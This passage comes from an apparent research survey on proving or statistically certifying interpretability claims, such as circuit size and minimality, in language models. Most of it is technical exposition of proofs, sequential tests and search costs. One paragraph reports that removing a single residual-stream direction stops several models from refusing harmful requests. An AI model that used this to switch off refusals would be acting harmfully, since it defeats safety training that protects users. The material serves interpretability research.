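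The obstacle is again that a proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, even when the worst cases of different parts cannot occur together. If one part of a model adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is 0 or 1, their total is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, and concludes that the total could be −1.

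Gross and colleagues recovered some of this loss by splitting one of the two parts into its average and a small remainder. They could then combine the average exactly with the other part. This raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% accuracy with a proof of about the same length. The method worked because they knew which quantities varied together, but what they call structureless noise has no such pattern to use.

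They ran into this with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices together. The table of scores is close to a single simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the table with it causes little error. To save computation, they also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. The proof then had to assume that the errors in the separate matrices combined in the worst possible way, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee worthless. To avoid this, they had to multiply out the matrices, which makes the proof longer.

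A made-up example shows how depth could make this worse. Suppose each of 96 layers adds an unexplained error equal to 1% of the signal. If the errors have random signs, they typically add up to about 10% of the signal. If someone writing a proof has to assume that they all point the same way, the total is 96%. If they must also assume that every layer enlarges earlier errors by 10%, the total is more than 900 times the signal. Even when experiments show that the real error is small, proving it requires a reason why it is small, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. A sparse explanation that is nearly perfect in experiments could still lack a short proof.

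Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical behaviour. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, would rather keep the guarantees. They propose borrowing tools from physics, where researchers can sometimes work out which fine detail doesn't affect behaviour at a larger scale. Their paper sets out a research agenda, which nobody has yet used to certify a language model.

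### One set that works

Statistical certificates don't require a proof over all inputs. Researchers fix a population of prompts and measure how often they can change the model's answer to that of a second prompt by swapping in a few attention heads' outputs from the second prompt. The claim "at most k heads suffice" means that swapping the outputs of some set of k or fewer heads works more than, say, 90% of the time.

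To certify that the success rate is above 90%, the researchers keep a running score of how much better the results fit that claim than a rate of 90% or less. In a simple version, the score compares a rate of 100% with a rate of 90%, so each success multiplies it by 1/0.9. After 29 successes in a row, the score passes 20 and they can stop. If the true rate is 90% or less, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so they can check the results after every trial without weakening the guarantee.

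Proving the claim requires only one set of heads that works. The models that He and colleagues audited had up to 10^26 sets of the permitted size, but this added almost no work, because a search first picked out a few promising sets and only those had to be tested for the certificate. The gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold matters much more, because the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of that gap. With a 90% threshold, certifying a set that succeeds 91% of the time takes roughly four times as many trials as certifying one that succeeds 92% of the time.

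The researchers tested 223 such claims in seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of them. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, recalling capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Each certificate took between 32 and 45,000 interventions. For 89% of the certificates, the number fell within a range the researchers had registered beforehand.

Certificates guard against a common mistake. Researchers usually estimate the success rates of many sets on one batch of prompts and report the best, which favours sets that were lucky. He and colleagues found that in GPT-2-sized models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

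The same approach works for a safety behaviour. Using 120 to 200 interventions per model, He and colleagues certified in five models that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of the harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards.

These sets of heads are far from full explanations. In GPT-2 small, three heads are enough to carry the answer to the indirect-object task, while the circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26. The set of three is smaller because He and colleagues leave the rest of the model running, including all the heads that determine where those three attend.

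### Every smaller set that fails

To show that a circuit of three heads is the smallest that suffices, one has to show that every single head and every pair fails. Each test takes few runs. A pair that succeeded more than 90% of the time would fail twice in a row less than 1% of the time, so about two failures are enough to rule it out. Testing many sets does not require a stricter standard for each. If the circuit is not the smallest, some smaller set works, and the conclusion is wrong only if the test mistakenly rejects that set.

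Ruling out every pair of heads takes many interventions because there are so many pairs. Models with 336 to 576 heads have 56,280 to 165,600 pairs, and He and colleagues needed between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions to rule them all out. They certified all 118 claims of this kind that they tested. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of certificate together established the exact size of the smallest set. They tested pairs only in models with at most 200,000 pairs, which excluded their largest model, with 784 heads and about 307,000 pairs.

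| Study | Largest network | What the guarantee covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, one attention head | Accuracy on all 17 million inputs | 2^21 to 2^47 operations |
| Hadad and colleagues | 72 units | Match with the network near sampled images | Up to about 1.5 hours per circuit |
| Anani and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Same circuit if some examples change | About 2.4 times one search |
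| He and colleagues, "at most k suffice" | 7.6 billion parameters | Success rate on a population of prompts | 32 to 45,000 interventions |
| He and colleagues, "no pair suffices" | 576 heads | Failure of every pair on the same kind of population | 100,000 to 300,000 interventions |

The studies in the table differ in scale mostly because they guarantee different things. The only certificates for models with billions of parameters are statistical, and they apply only to the population of prompts the researchers sampled from. They don't cover attempts to bypass a model's safety training, for example, unless that population includes them.

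### From 576 heads to 9,216

The 9,216 heads of GPT-3 form about 42 million pairs and 1.3 × 10^11 triples. The table assumes two interventions per set, as in the smaller models, and a rate of 1,000 interventions per second, which is invented for illustration.

| To show that no set of this size works | Sets to rule out | Time at 1,000 interventions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 9,216 | 18 seconds |
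| 2 heads | 42 million | About a day |
| 3 heads | 1.3 × 10^11 | About 8 years |
| 4 heads | 3 × 10^14 | About 19,000 years |

Faster hardware would let an exhaustive search cover sets only one or two heads larger. Showing by such a search that a 26-head circuit is the smallest possible would require ruling out about 10^74 sets of 25 heads. Searching over neurons is harder still, because GPT-3 has about 4.7 million of them, which form 1.1 × 10^13 pairs.

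For a 10^11-parameter model, certifying that a given small set *suffices* would be much easier than certifying that it is the smallest. It should take about as many interventions as in a smaller model, if a search finds a set that clears the threshold by a similar margin. If the compute for a run grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each intervention would take about 23 times as much compute in GPT-3 as in the 7.6-billion-parameter model. That is expensive but feasible for a company that can train such a model.

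Wang and colleagues' tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality do not solve this problem. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* constructs circuits that pass all three tests even though a smaller circuit also passes them. It also reports incomplete circuits that become complete when parts are removed.

### Showing that no small explanation exists

Showing that a behaviour has only dense explanations requires ruling out every sparse one, which takes a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues describe a shortcut that can avoid testing each candidate. They define a *blocking set* as a group of units whose removal breaks every faithful circuit, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set. If adding units can never break a faithful circuit, one can confirm that a group is a blocking set by checking that its removal breaks the full model.

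Suppose removing A breaks the model, and so does removing B and C together, or B and D together. Any sufficient circuit must then contain A, and either B or both C and D. The smallest set that meets this condition is {A, B}, which shows that no single unit is enough without testing each one. In the digit network, Hadad and colleagues collected blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some of the circuits they had found matched the resulting lower limit on size, which proved that those circuits were the smallest possible.

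Removing heads could in principle establish density with relatively few tests. If removing each of 1,000 heads on its own broke a behaviour, 1,000 tests would show that every sufficient circuit has at least 1,000 heads. But if a head has two backups, removing it alone doesn't break the behaviour, and the blocking set (the heads that must be removed together to break it) has to include all three. Searching for blocking sets of three among 9,216 heads means checking 1.3 × 10^11 triples.

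The shortcut also fails if adding units can break a working circuit. In the toy network used earlier to define minimality, removing v1 breaks the full network, but the circuit {v2, v4} works perfectly without it. Oskin's ablations suggest that real language models behave this way on some predictions, so a head that seems necessary in the full model might not belong to every sufficient circuit.

Without a certificate, a failed search shows very little. Suppose a researcher tests a million random triples of heads in GPT-3 and none of them works. At 95% confidence, at most about 3 in a million triples work, but that could still be 390,000 triples. A guided search covers the promising candidates better, but it can miss any that its ranking method scores too low. This happened with neuron circuits, which looked dense until Arora and colleagues changed what they counted and how they ranked it.
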